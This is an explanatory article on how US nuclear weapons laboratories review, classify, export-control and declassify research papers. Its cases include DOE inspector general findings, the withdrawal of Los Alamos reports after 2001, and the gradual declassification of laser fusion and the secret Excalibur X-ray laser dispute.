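In 1995 the Los Alamos Classification Group normally took three days to process a paper that was not in a DUSA, apparently not counting the time the author's own classifier needed. Templeton's 2021 guide gives no typical time for any of the three reviews and leaves the author to propose a deadline.

Sandia's guides do not give a standard time either. In 2007, the lab's interns had to submit their work by 23 July for a symposium on 2 August, which gave the reviewers ten days. The interns could not mark their requests as urgent because there were too many interns.

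A paper that raises a new classification question can take much longer, because the question has to go to DOE headquarters. No current average review time for any of the three laboratories appears to be public, so claims that review is slow or fast are hard to judge.

### A reviewer without authority

In June 2021 DOE's inspector general received an anonymous complaint that a Triad employee at Los Alamos had been impersonating a derivative classifier for over a year. The complaint gave the example of a document that the employee had reviewed in February 2020 and marked as Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, a type of controlled unclassified information that only appointed officials may identify.

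The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (DOE-OIG-22-25, 2022) confirmed the complaint. It also shows that Los Alamos already knew about the problem and that the laboratory's own investigations had found five documents the employee had reviewed. An authorised classifier reread all five and agreed with the employee's marking of each. No information had reached anyone unauthorised to have it.

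The employee seems to have made an honest mistake, if the explanation given to the laboratory's investigators was true. A manager had shown the employee an unofficial list of classifiers that included the employee's name. The employee had also taken a course called "Email Derivative Classifier" and believed it gave full authority, although it covered only emails. The investigators found no document naming the employee as a classifier.

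Unofficial lists existed because some parts of the laboratory thought they could keep better lists than the Classification Office. They had some reason to think so, because in October 2020 the list on the official website was nine months out of date. The unauthorised employee pointed this out to the office, which explained that the page belonged to an old system and that the new one updated instantly. The following month someone noticed that the laboratory's classification policy and its handbook for classifiers still linked to the old page, and the office corrected both in December.

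RASSTI would have stopped the employee, because it lets authors choose only from a list of authorised classifiers. A related system, the Review Only System (ROSY), does the same for documents that are not for release. But staff did not have to use either system for internal documents, and these five documents were all internal.

The annual audit could not have caught the problem either. DOE requires each site to check a sample of its classification decisions every year, partly to confirm that the people who made them had the authority to do so. Los Alamos drew its sample from RASSTI and a database of classified publications, so an internal document that was in neither could not be selected. The laboratory was therefore looking for unauthorised reviewers mainly among documents that its software already prevented them from reviewing.

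The inspectors also blamed training and staffing. The annual security course explained where to find the official list, but the test had no question about it, and the employee admitted skipping the material and going straight to the test. DOE had found in 2017 that the Classification Office had too few people to train classifiers and keep track of them. The office was still short-staffed in 2019, and a DOE evaluation did not find its staffing sufficient until August 2021.

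The risk is fairly low for published papers, since anything submitted for release has to go through RASSTI. It is greater for colleagues who rely on an internal document's marking when they share it or reuse its contents. Collins (1996) described a related problem in *Public Releasability of Technical Information*. Some internal documents in the laboratory's report collection looked unclassified and harmless only because nobody had ever reviewed them.

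The inspector general made four recommendations to the DOE field office that oversees Triad:

- make sure that all employees know where to find the official, up-to-date list of classifiers;
- end the use of unofficial lists;
- add test questions on how to find an authorised classifier, and stop employees from skipping to the end of the training;
- check internal documents periodically to confirm that only authorised classifiers have reviewed them.

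The National Nuclear Security Administration accepted all four and promised to complete the work by 30 September 2022.

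## Export control and other limits on unclassified papers

Export control can still block a paper that has passed both classification reviews at Los Alamos. Classification keeps information from everyone who lacks a clearance and a need to know it. Export control restricts only transfers to foreign countries and foreign persons, so a laboratory may be free to give export-controlled information to an American manufacturer. Because journals have readers everywhere, however, a laboratory cannot publish a design that the law forbids it to show to a foreign engineer.

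Scientists can export technical information without sending it abroad. Berkeley Lab, a civilian Department of Energy laboratory run by the University of California, warns its staff that describing such information to a foreign colleague in California, or showing that person around, can count as an export. Commerce Department rules call this a "deemed export". A scientist can therefore break the law by sharing a draft with a foreign co-author, long before submitting it to a journal.

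### Three sets of export rules

The departments of State, Commerce and Energy each control a different kind of technical information.

| Rules | Department | Main subject | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Traffic in Arms Regulations | State | Military equipment on the US Munitions List, and technical data about it | Information in the public domain, including fundamental research at accredited universities |
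| Export Administration Regulations | Commerce | "Dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have civilian and military uses | Published information, and fundamental research that its authors intend to publish |
| Part 810 of Title 10, Code of Federal Regulations | Energy | Nuclear technology and help for foreign nuclear programmes, such as reactor design, enrichment and reprocessing | Publicly available information, and the results of fundamental research |

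Other laws can apply too. *Updated Export Control Disclaimer for 41 CFR 109 and DOE G580.1A* (Stern, Figueroa and Mayers, 2022), a notice NNSA's lawyers wrote to accompany government property, also lists the Espionage Act, the Trading with the Enemy Act and a separate set of rules on nuclear equipment.

In all three sets of rules, "fundamental research" essentially means basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the Commerce rules, researchers lose the exemption if they accept limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. Under the State rules, a university loses it by accepting limits on publication, or by taking government funding with specific controls on who may see the results.

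The Commerce rules are also easier on authors in what they count as published. Unclassified technology counts once anyone can obtain it without restriction, and a manuscript counts once its author submits it to a journal for open publication. An author who is otherwise free to publish can therefore end Commerce's control by submitting the paper. Under the State rules, information can enter the public domain in several ways, including through bookshops, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. The most relevant way for an unpublished government paper is public release with the approval of the responsible government department.

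The weapons laboratories probably cannot use the State Department's clause on fundamental research, because it covers only accredited institutions of higher learning. Berkeley Lab counts itself as a university for this purpose because the University of California manages it. Los Alamos could have argued the same when the university ran it directly. Triad, which now runs Los Alamos, has two university systems among its partners but is not itself a university, and Sandia's operator belongs to Honeywell.

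Release review also complicates the export control exemption for fundamental research. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that research becomes subject to export control if they let a sponsor approve the results in advance or choose which ones they may publish. The weapons laboratories require advance approval, so on a strict reading of Berkeley's test, almost none of their work would count as fundamental research until the review was over. Berkeley's advice may be more cautious than the law requires, and a protein biologist has a better claim to the exemption than a shock physicist. Still, unlike many university physicists, an author at a weapons laboratory cannot assume that unclassified work is free of export control.

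A paper's exemption may not extend to the software and physical products of the research. Berkeley Lab treats physical products as subject to export control, along with any software it has not released as open source. A laboratory might therefore publish an article about a simulation but need a licence to send the code to a foreign collaborator.

For comparison, Berkeley Lab's policy is to refuse research that comes with limits on publication. Even so, under its publications guidance, a specialist in each division must check papers for export-controlled information before they enter the lab's publication review.

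### The 2025 inspection

On 26 February 2024 the Department of Energy (DOE) inspector general received a hotline complaint alleging that NNSA's laboratories were publishing research in violation of the State Department's arms rules and two DOE orders. Inspectors worked on the case from May 2024 to May 2025 and examined four papers, three from Los Alamos and one from Livermore. In August 2025 the inspector general's office reported in DOE-OIG-25-28 that it had not substantiated the allegation.

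Livermore's reviewers found no export-controlled information in their laboratory's article. They also found no problem with operations security, the practice of withholding harmless-looking details that could help an adversary work out something sensitive. The inspectors accepted these conclusions, relying on the rules, interviews and the laboratory's records. Their report is good evidence that Livermore followed its procedure, but it mentions no independent technical reading of the article, so it is weaker evidence that the reviewers were right.

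The three Los Alamos papers were more complicated because the laboratory's reviewers had found information in each that the arms rules cover. Under those rules, giving such data to a foreign person requires approval from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls unless an exemption applies. Los Alamos used the exemption in section 125.4(b)(13) of the rules, which covers technical data that the "cognizant" department or agency, or a particular Pentagon office, has approved for public release.

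The regulation still uses an old name for that office, the Office of Freedom of Information and Security Review. The office split in two in 2006, and the half that reviews documents has been called the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review since 2014. This office approved all three papers.

NNSA officials doubted that this was the right route. They told the inspectors that the Pentagon office reviews papers for national security concerns and has no authority to interpret the arms rules or decide whether a paper contains information covered by those rules. The officials had been advising the laboratories' export control officers to go to the State Department instead. But NNSA had issued no guidance of its own, and the officials said they could advise the contractors but not order them to use a particular process. The laboratories' staff replied that they were registered under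 the arms rules and so could use the rules' exemptions.

The officials' objection is not very strong for these three papers. Los Alamos had already identified the controlled information and needed the Pentagon office only to approve public release, which is that office's job. The objection matters more if a laboratory is unsure whether the arms rules cover a result and takes the Pentagon's approval as the answer. It is also uncertain whether a Defense Department office can approve the release of research that belongs to the Department of Energy. The exemption names the office without limiting it to defence research, but it also refers to approval by the cognizant agency, which for most laboratory research seems to be the Department of Energy.

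Los Alamos and Livermore each routinely send the Pentagon office just under two papers a week. Los Alamos sent 94 of its 12,263 publications in 2024, or 0.8%, and Livermore sent 96 of 1,202 in the 2024 fiscal year, or 8%. The numbers sent are easier to compare than the percentages, because the laboratories probably did not count publications in the same way. Los Alamos had about ten times as many publications as Livermore but does not have ten times the staff. The inspectors describe its total as "journal article publications", but it is so large that it probably includes talks, reports and other items that receive release numbers. The inspectors did not report how many papers the Pentagon office rejected.

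They recommended that NNSA's field offices at Los Alamos and Livermore ask the State Department for a formal advisory opinion on the exemption and follow the resulting guidance. They also suggested that NNSA's acting administrator request an opinion on the agency's research generally, since other sites might be doing the same thing. NNSA accepted the recommendations and said the field offices would submit their requests by 31 December 2025.

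No State Department answer appears to have become public by December 2026, and it is unclear whether the field offices met the deadline. The laboratories would need another approver for about 190 papers a year if the department decided against them. The exemption might also change. According to PRIA's *State Dept Seeks Comments on Secret Defense Export Form*, a web page that summarises federal notices, the State Department was reviewing the munitions list and related licence exemptions, with comments due by 30 November 2026. The page does not list the exemptions.

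### Controlled unclassified information

Export-controlled information is one kind of controlled unclassified information. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 471.7, Controlled Unclassified Information* defines the whole class as information that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. In principle, then, a line manager who wants to hold back a paper as sensitive must be able to point to such a rule. Besides export control, the kinds most likely to affect a laboratory paper are:

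- **Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information:** certain details of nuclear facilities, their security and nuclear weapons;
- **naval nuclear propulsion information:** details of the reactors that power submarines and aircraft carriers;
- **commercial information:** a partner company's secrets, and some results of joint research, which the government can agree to protect for up to five years;
- **personal information:** for example, medical details in a study of workers exposed to plutonium.

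Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information is the closest of these to classified information. Section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act created it, and the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008) prohibits its unauthorised dissemination. Information qualifies if its release would significantly increase the likelihood that someone could make a nuclear weapon illegally, or steal or sabotage nuclear material. The category can include facts about weapon design that used to be Restricted Data, so the government can declassify such a fact and still keep it from the public.

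The government has been slow to standardise its labels. An executive order set up the controlled unclassified information programme in 2010 to replace agencies' own markings, such as the Department of Energy's "Official Use Only". At Oak Ridge, UCOR set 1 September 2026 for its general switch to the new markings. The rules changed again in August 2026, when a new Department of Energy security order cancelled Order 471.7 for the facilities and activities that the new order covers.

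The department also rewrote its rules on scientific publications that month. It had already replaced Order 241.1B, the version the inspectors cited, in October 2024. The Department of Energy's *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026) requires laboratories to make their results public "immediately", subject to the usual protections, and defines this as "as soon as practicable following publication". It also adds a step before publication for some unclassified research. The department's "Science and Technology Risk Matrix" lists technologies that it considers sensitive. If completed research falls under a topic that the matrix marks as restricted, the contractor must notify both the office that sponsored the work and the office responsible for the laboratory before publishing.

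The order requires notice before publication but does not mention permission, though a laboratory would be unlikely to ignore an objection from the office that funds its research. The matrix is separate from export law. Berkeley Lab describes it as a departmental mandate and, when screening exports, applies it only to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The notice requirement is not limited to those countries, presumably because published papers are available there too.

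### Declassified reports that still needed a review

Restrictions on unclassified information kept many old Los Alamos reports from the public for years after the laboratory had declassified them. At first, a report could usually be released once it was declassified. From the 1970s the department required a further review, on the grounds that declassified information could still harm national security. Collins (1997) explains in *Providing Internet Access to Los Alamos National Laboratory Technical Reports* that most of the laboratory's declassified reports had not been through this second review. They remained in a vault that required a clearance to enter.

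Kenneth Collins worked in the laboratory's library, which began scanning its unclassified reports in 1994 so that it could put them online. The staff first had to find out which ones they could release. They spent about a year with the Classification Group working out what the markings on the covers meant. Collins describes several puzzles in his 1996 paper:

- "Official Use Only" on a report from 1950 was a classification marking, although the same words later meant a restriction on unclassified information.
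- "Limited access" and similar labels were local inventions with no stated reason or expiry date. Authors had sometimes added them after a report was already in circulation.
- "Applied Technology" was meant to keep valuable technology from foreign competitors. Officials had added it to some reports retrospectively, so one copy might carry the warning and another might not.
- For about 20 years, formal classified reports carried a notice that nobody could copy them without written consent. The library could find no clear reason for it.

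The library also found that it was restricting reports that the public could order from a government information centre. In some cases this was because the department's technical information office used to start filming reports at the title page, and so missed warnings that Los Alamos had printed on the cover. The library and the Classification Group agreed to treat a report as releasable if the public could already get it from such a centre, except for classified reports, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information and reports from a mass declassification between 1971 and 1975. The mass declassification had been so unreliable that Los Alamos no longer accepted its decisions without a later check.

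The group initially decided to release all declassified reports from Rover, a programme to build a nuclear-powered rocket, without reading them individually. It then reversed the decision because the reports might contain other sensitive information, and required a formal review of each one.

Between August 1995 and August 1996 the Classification Group reviewed 1,280 declassified Los Alamos reports and, according to Collins, approved 1,247 of them, or 97.4%. Nearly all of these reports had been unavailable only because nobody had reviewed them. The group had to review the whole collection to find the 33 it did not approve. Collins calls the staff who did this "scarce personnel resources", which helps explain why the reports had waited so long.

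### The reports that disappeared after 2001

Collins had asked in 1996 whether "publicly releasable" should mean the same for a paper report as for a file that anyone in the world could download. For a few years the laboratory treated the two the same. Its Library Without Walls project scanned more than 600,000 pages. Because a reader could print a single page without the cover, the library printed "Approved for public release" at the top and bottom of every page of the declassified reports. The public gained online access to thousands of reports in 1997, according to *Lost and Found* (2004), an issue of Steven Aftergood's newsletter Secrecy News, written for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

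The laboratory withdrew them after the attacks of 11 September 2001. FAS's *Los Alamos Technical Reports and Publications* dates the withdrawal to 2002, but it seems to have begun earlier. *Restrict Access to LANL Reports due to 911?* (Chiou 2001) quotes a reply from the library that a user of an engineering forum posted on 4 November 2001. The library wrote that it was changing the permissions on its files at NNSA's request and could not release any Los Alamos reports to the public until NNSA clarified the position. A forum post is weak evidence by itself, but the wording closely matches what the library told Aftergood years later.

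The catalogue stayed online, but Gregory Walker, an independent researcher who ran a website on nuclear history, found that its links now worked only for "selected government agencies". His page on the Trinity Atomic Web Site, *Los Alamos National Laboratory Publications (no longer) On-line*, lists the publications that were no longer available, including every issue of the magazine *Los Alamos Science*, which he suggested readers look for in university libraries. One missing issue contained the physicist Hans Bethe's comments on the history of the hydrogen bomb.

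Walker and another researcher, Carey Sublette, had already copied most of the reports, nearly ten gigabytes in all. FAS published an index and then began posting the files. Some of the indexed titles, such as "Simple critical mass calculations" and "Table of critical radii for tamped spheres", sound close enough to weapon design to worry an official. The danger is less obvious in "Radioactive decontamination tests on surgeon's gloves contaminated with plutonium". Another withdrawn report traced the origin of "Where is everybody?", Enrico Fermi's question about extraterrestrials.

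In Secrecy News, Aftergood argued that the public needs such reports. His example was a 1967 Los Alamos review of 34 accidents in which a nuclear chain reaction started or grew unintentionally, killing eight people in all. The history of such accidents was central to a dispute over a small research reactor at the University of California, Los Angeles. A citizens' group used technical reports to challenge the renewal of its licence, and the university permanently closed the reactor in 1984. The case supports public access to safety research, but it predates online reports by many years and so does not show that people need them on the web.

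By late 2001, the files had been public for about four years and other people had copies, so withdrawing them mainly affected readers who did not know where else to look. The case for withdrawal is that a searchable collection is easier for an adversary to use than scattered paper copies. That argument might have justified removing some reports, or never putting them online.

NASA made a similar choice in 2013, when it feared that its online database of technical reports contained export-controlled information. Under pressure from a member of Congress, it blocked the whole collection instead of searching for the problem documents. Secrecy News' *NASA Technical Report Database Partly Back Online* criticised the decision and noted that when the site returned, hundreds of thousands of documents were still unavailable pending review. Blocking a database is quick, but reopening it safely takes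 much longer because people have to review the documents. At the pace of the 1995–96 project at Los Alamos, reviewing 100,000 reports would take about 78 years.

Los Alamos also became more cautious about new reports. In 2004 its library told authors that it would restrict access to any report they sent for its web server unless they also returned an operations security form. In 2008 Aftergood asked for a 30-year-old history of the laboratory's early computers, which described a chess program for a machine called MANIAC. According to Secrecy News' *Computing at Los Alamos* (2008), a librarian apologised and replied that, because of an NNSA mandate and library policies, "we are unable to provide technical reports until further notice". Aftergood obtained a copy elsewhere and posted it. By May 2009 the library was advertising electronic copies of most of the laboratory's reports but did not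 make clear whether the public could open them.

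## Secrecy and declassification in two Livermore programmes

Before a laboratory can release a secret report in full, the government has to declassify the information in it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001) explains that this is a change of policy about a fact or concept, separate from the review of any document. One decision may allow the release of many documents, or very few if most of them also contain other information that is still secret. Such decisions affected what the public could learn about two Livermore programmes. Laser fusion became public piece by piece over 21 years. Details of the X-ray laser, a proposed weapon, stayed secret while scientists and officials argued about how well it worked.

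### How information is declassified

Anyone may propose that the government declassify a nuclear secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the proposal must be in writing and describe the information, but it need not give a reason. People with access to the secret must send their proposals by secure means. The regulation sets no deadline for an answer. Since outsiders can only guess at what is secret, the laboratories' scientists can probably make the most precise proposals.

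The director of the department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security decides whether to declassify Restricted Data. This official also hears appeals against decisions by the director of the Office of Classification, so declassifying a fact takes a more senior official than classifying it. The considerations are the same as those for classifying new information. The regulation forbids officials to keep information secret to hide an error, spare someone embarrassment or restrain competition. Declassifying Formerly Restricted Data also requires the Defense Department's agreement. If the two departments cannot agree, the president decides under the Atomic Energy Act.

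One declassification decision, the U.S. Department of Energy's undated *Declassification Determination*, is only two sentences long. The first makes the legal finding that the public can have the information "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The second declassifies the results of LASNEX, a computer program that simulates laser fusion, for fusion targets that are themselves unclassified.

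The government cannot reverse a decision to declassify Restricted Data, because the Act's definition of the category excludes anything the government has declassified. Since 2013 the Act has let the department return some information to the category, but only information that had moved to one of two related secret categories, Formerly Restricted Data and Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information. A reviewer who releases a document by mistake does not declassify the secrets in it. An official who is unsure whether to declassify a fact therefore has a reason to wait, since the department can always release it later.

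### Laser fusion and the hydrogen bomb

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission bomb goes off first, and its X-rays fill the casing and compress a separate container of fusion fuel. Laser fusion tries to compress a fuel pellet small enough to sit on a fingertip in a similar way, using a laser instead of a fission bomb. There are two main methods. In direct drive, the laser beams strike the pellet itself. In indirect drive, they heat the inside of a small metal cavity, called a hohlraum, and X-rays from its walls compress the pellet. Indirect drive is much closer to how the bomb works.

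The idea came from bomb designers. In *Contributions to the Genesis and Progress of ICF*, John Nuckolls (2007) describes using Livermore's weapons programs in 1960 to calculate whether X-rays could ignite a milligram of fuel without an atomic bomb. Inertial confinement fusion (ICF) is the general name for this approach. Nuckolls began before anyone had demonstrated a laser, and considered supplying the energy with a plasma jet or a very fast pellet gun. The laboratory's weapon designers thought his tiny targets were science fiction, and his many classified memos became known as "Nuckolls' Nickel Novels".

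The Atomic Energy Commission had to separate this work from ordinary laser physics. AEC's *Lasers and nuclear weapons* (1969), a classification bulletin, left scientists free to heat an isolated lump of a single material with a focused beam, but classified the use of surrounding matter's inertia to compress a plasma. A second bulletin, AEC's *Lasers and their Applications* (1970), listed calculations and experiments on using laser light "to implode materials to high compression" among the secret subjects.

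### KMS Fusion

Keith Brueckner crossed that line from outside the weapons laboratories. He was a theoretical physicist at the University of California, San Diego, who had consulted for Los Alamos in 1953 and knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. In 1968 the commission sent him to a fusion conference in Novosibirsk, and afterwards he began to compute what a laser would do to a sphere of fuel. He told the historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008), that he had expected the beam to boil off the surface. In the computer model, the pressure at the surface also drove the rest of the sphere inwards, compressing it and setting off fusion.

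Brueckner took the idea to Keeve "Kip" Siegel, a former physics professor whose company was KMS Industries. When Brueckner told the government about it in October 1969, officials ordered both men to stop work at once, according to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which is based on a talk by Wellerstein. The officials suspected Brueckner of trying to profit from secrets he had learned as a government contractor, and threatened him with jail when he persisted. James Tuck, a Los Alamos physicist, accused him of stealing the idea.

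Brueckner told Wellerstein that he had not known of any earlier work at Livermore, but conceded that his knowledge of the hydrogen bomb must have influenced his designs to some extent. A classification rule could not easily account for this influence, because Brueckner could not forget what he knew and nobody could say how much of his design he would have produced without it.

The commission eventually let the work go ahead. KMS Fusion opened a laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with about 40 scientists and money from Siegel and an oil company. Brueckner remembered the commission as strict but fair, and thought it had delayed the company by only a few months. Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a different impression. The letters are probably the better guide to how the two sides felt, since Brueckner was looking back almost 40 years.

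Today only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify information that a private party produces without a government contract. The decision must be in writing, and the department must announce in the Federal Register that it has made one. Under this rule, Siegel would have had a named official to argue with. The rule might not have helped Brueckner, because his early calculations had government funding.

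Siegel told newspapers that the government was trying to silence his company. In May 1972 the commission allowed Nuckolls to speak about laser fusion at a public conference, and in September he and three colleagues published a paper in *Nature*. Scienceline presents this as a response to Siegel's press campaign. Nuckolls dates the start of declassification to 1971, so the campaign may not have been the only cause.

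Brueckner had no advance notice of the *Nature* paper and was upset that it contained material he had not been free to publish himself. The paper let physicists anywhere work on laser compression and removed most of KMS's commercial advantage. The commission was in an awkward position because it decided what was secret and also funded the laboratory that was KMS's main rival. The present ban on using secrecy to restrain competition would not prevent a repetition, because the harm to KMS came from the release of information.

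KMS failed for technical reasons. It announced in 1974 that its implosions had produced neutrons, a sign of fusion, but the fuel never ignited. Brueckner's early calculations had predicted ignition with about a kilojoule of laser energy, which he later said was too low by a factor of a thousand. He left in 1974, and Siegel had a fatal stroke the next year while asking a congressional committee for support. The company had not understood how evenly it needed to squeeze the pellet. A hohlraum helps with this by using X-rays to do the squeezing. Brueckner had known for two decades that the hydrogen bomb used X-rays in this way, so secrecy does not explain the oversight.

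### What Livermore could publish, and when

In 1972 the commission released much less than Livermore knew. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, scientists could now discuss how laser light implodes a single-material pellet, how dense and hot the fuel must become, and how to vary the laser's power during the pulse. The *Nature* paper could therefore describe direct drive, but it had to omit layered pellets and the hohlraum, which had been central to Nuckolls's scheme since 1960.

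By 1975 the American programme had largely abandoned direct drive for indirect drive, but for several years afterwards its scientists could openly discuss only direct drive. The department released information about indirect drive a little at a time.

| Year | What became unclassified |
|---|---|
| 1972 | Laser implosion of a pellet made of one material; shaping of the laser pulse |
| 1974 | Pellets with several layers; two- and three-dimensional calculations |
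| 1979 | The fact that some targets trap radiation and use it to compress separate fuel |
| 1983 | The fact that designers of X-ray-driven targets usually consider symmetry, stability and early heating of the fuel |
| 1988 | The fact that beams can enter a hollow chamber through holes and create trapped energy that drives the target |
| 1990 | The number and purpose of the holes; simple hohlraum shapes; most hohlraum materials; approved sketches without dimensions |
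| 1993 | Almost everything about laboratory hohlraums up to a set temperature |

Some of these releases revealed little. Any physicist could have guessed the facts that the department declassified in 1983. In 1988 it let authors mention energy trapped in a chamber only if they did not say what kind of energy it was, apparently to keep this separate from its 1979 acknowledgement that some targets trap radiation. Livermore authors in those years could not simply avoid secret subjects, because one sentence about a target might be publishable while a slightly more detailed version was Restricted Data.

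Foreign scientists did not have to follow these rules. The CIA's *Science and Weapons Review* of 26 November 1993 reported that countries with nuclear weapons classified most of their research on indirect drive. Japan, which has no such weapons, had an advanced programme that used it, and European groups were working with the Japanese on targets. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported that the Department of Energy, when it announced its December 1993 declassification, acknowledged that foreign papers often repeated results American scientists had obtained earlier but could not publish.

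That decision covered hohlraums with peak temperatures of up to 350 electronvolts, or about four million degrees. But experiments meant to study weapons stayed secret, as did certain data on how heavy elements absorb radiation. Results from classified computer programs also stayed secret until the department had reviewed them.

John Lindl, who had worked on fusion at Livermore since 1972, could then publish a full account, which let specialists without clearances examine nearly two decades of work. His 92-page review appeared in the journal *Physics of Plasmas* in November 1995. It described hohlraum experiments from the late 1970s onwards and discussed Halite-Centurion, a secret programme in which Livermore and Los Alamos had tested fusion targets with radiation from underground nuclear explosions. Carey Sublette (1995), in *Review of ICF Article*, counted 57 unpublished documents among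 Lindl's 266 references, mostly formerly classified Livermore reports.

The secrecy had a real justification. Sublette describes hydrogen bombs as "essentially enormous indirect-drive" fusion systems, so a detailed paper on hohlraums might have helped a country trying to design a bomb. Bombs and laser targets have also become closer in size. The first hydrogen bomb was about 4,000 times as wide as an early laser target, but a small modern warhead is only 20 to 30 times as wide as the target planned for the National Ignition Facility, the giant laser that Livermore later built. The department promoted that laser partly as a way to study weapons physics without nuclear tests.

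However, part of Lindl's paper covers how laser light behaves inside a hohlraum, and Sublette considers most of that irrelevant to bombs, which contain no laser. The department could probably have released this part earlier at little risk. The case for keeping the general method secret was also much weaker by 1993 than in 1972, because Japan was already using it. By then, secrecy mainly deprived American scientists of credit and outside criticism, although a weapon designer could still have used precise American data to judge which foreign results to trust.

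### The X-ray laser

The X-ray laser was meant to turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams that could destroy missiles. Livermore's original design was called Excalibur. The work mattered to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme, because the laser might become an American weapon and a Soviet version might threaten American satellites.

Livermore tested the idea with underground nuclear explosions. Everyone who reviewed the results agreed that the tests had produced X-ray laser light, but its power was uncertain because the intense pulse affected the instrument that measured it. In November 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported that the instrument had a design flaw. GAO rejected the phrase "design flaw" in its review for Congress, *SDI Program* (1986), but confirmed that some past calculations of the laser's power had been inaccurate. GAO added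 that it could not explain in an unclassified document how it had reached its conclusion about the flaw, so the public could not check its reasoning.

By then Livermore's leaders were already arguing about what the laboratory's scientists had told the government. Edward Teller, a co-founder of Livermore who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, was the laser's best-known advocate. Lowell Wood, one of Nuckolls's co-authors on the *Nature* paper, also promoted it. Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the programme, thought both men were exaggerating. The fullest public account of their dispute is GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988).

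In December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that three measured properties of the laser were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the project was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a letter that changed "quantitative" to "qualitative", meaning that the results matched the predictions less closely than Teller had claimed. He also wanted to tell Keyworth that basic physics questions remained. Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that Woodruff not send the letter. Batzel reasoned that Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

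A year later, Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, an arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. He described a much brighter design called Super-Excalibur, which existed mainly as theory. He told Nitze that a single device "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down all the Soviet Union's land-based missiles. Woodruff drafted a reply that called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel did not want this letter sent either, partly because it discussed budgets outside the normal channels. He suggested that Woodruff see Nitze in person.

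Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985 and filed a grievance with the University of California, which then ran Livermore, in April 1987. He complained that Batzel had blocked his corrections and later moved him to an entry-level position. The grievance became public that October in the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987). Asked which statements had been wrong, Woodruff told the newspaper that the public would never know because the information was "legitimately classified".

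GAO's findings do not fully support either side. Woodruff and other Livermore officials had made claims similar to most of those he challenged. In January 1984 he wrote to Keyworth and others that two of the three measured properties were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The scientists GAO interviewed disagreed on whether Teller and Wood had been accurate. GAO used Livermore's official statements as its standard of comparison and did not try to determine whether they were correct, so its findings show that optimism about the laser was common at Livermore, but not that it was justified. A congressman later asked GAO to retract the report, and according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), it refused.

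### Management and classification

Batzel stopped Woodruff's letters as a manager. Classification was not the obstacle, because Nitze and Keyworth were already receiving secret information about the laser and Woodruff could have written to them through the same secure channels. Woodruff gave both men his views in person, including for about two hours with Nitze, but he left Nitze nothing in writing. He never discussed the laser with McFarlane, and he could not get a meeting with William Casey, the director of the CIA. Wood had briefed Casey in April 1985 using test results that Livermore soon had to correct.

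Energy Secretary John Herrington also put pressure on weapons scientists. He sided with Teller and complained that opponents of missile defence were exploiting Woodruff's remarks, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. A government could put the same pressure on scientists who do unclassified work.

Classification mainly limited who could criticize the programme. GAO interviewed the critics named in the 1985 newspaper article and found that all of them were programme participants or peer reviewers. A university physicist without a clearance could not examine the measurements. The Department of Energy also drew its investigators from a small group, choosing a former president of Sandia and a former director of Livermore to look into Woodruff's complaint. The need for clearances narrowed the choice, though the department could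 presumably have found cleared physicists with fewer ties to the laboratories.

Secrecy also made the public argument hard to follow. In its 1988 report, GAO replaced classified details with general words in brackets. Teller's date for achieving Excalibur became "[in the foreseeable future]", so readers could not judge whether the date had been reasonable.

The two effects reinforced each other. In an open field, Woodruff could have published his doubts, and other physicists could have checked Teller's claims. Because the subject was secret, official letters and briefings mattered much more, and Batzel had a say over Woodruff's letters.

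Criticism inside the secret system had some effect. Livermore's own scientists found the measurement problem, and in July 1985 the laboratory gave the missile defence office revised figures, a month after briefing it on the old ones. Brueckner told Wellerstein that scientists at Los Alamos thought Livermore had misinterpreted its data. Rival laboratories with access to the same secrets can provide some of the criticism that outsiders would, but they also compete for the same money.

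The case for secrecy was stronger for the X-ray laser than for laser fusion. The X-ray laser depended on a nuclear explosive, and accurate figures for its brightness could have helped the Soviet Union build one or defend against it. Even Woodruff accepted that the details should stay secret. It is less clear that the government needed to hide the estimated completion dates, although Soviet planners might have used them to judge how soon the device could become a threat. There is no evidence that officials classified the measurements to avoid embarrassment, which the current rules forbid. But classifying measurements for good reasons can still keep embarrassing results from the public.

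### The openness initiative and its reversal

After the Cold War, critics of secrecy used the X-ray laser as an example. Franklin Hoke's *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath* cited a December 1983 Excalibur test that had met its immediate objectives but led to controversy. By then the government had begun to reconsider what it kept secret. In her speech *Openness* on 7 December 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary promised a new commitment to openness now that the Cold War was over.

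The declassification of laser fusion was part of her initiative. She also disclosed that the government had kept a fifth of its nuclear tests secret, and gave figures for plutonium production. The department then held 28 public meetings and began to review all its classification policy, which at the time filled more than 50 headquarters guides and about 800 local ones.

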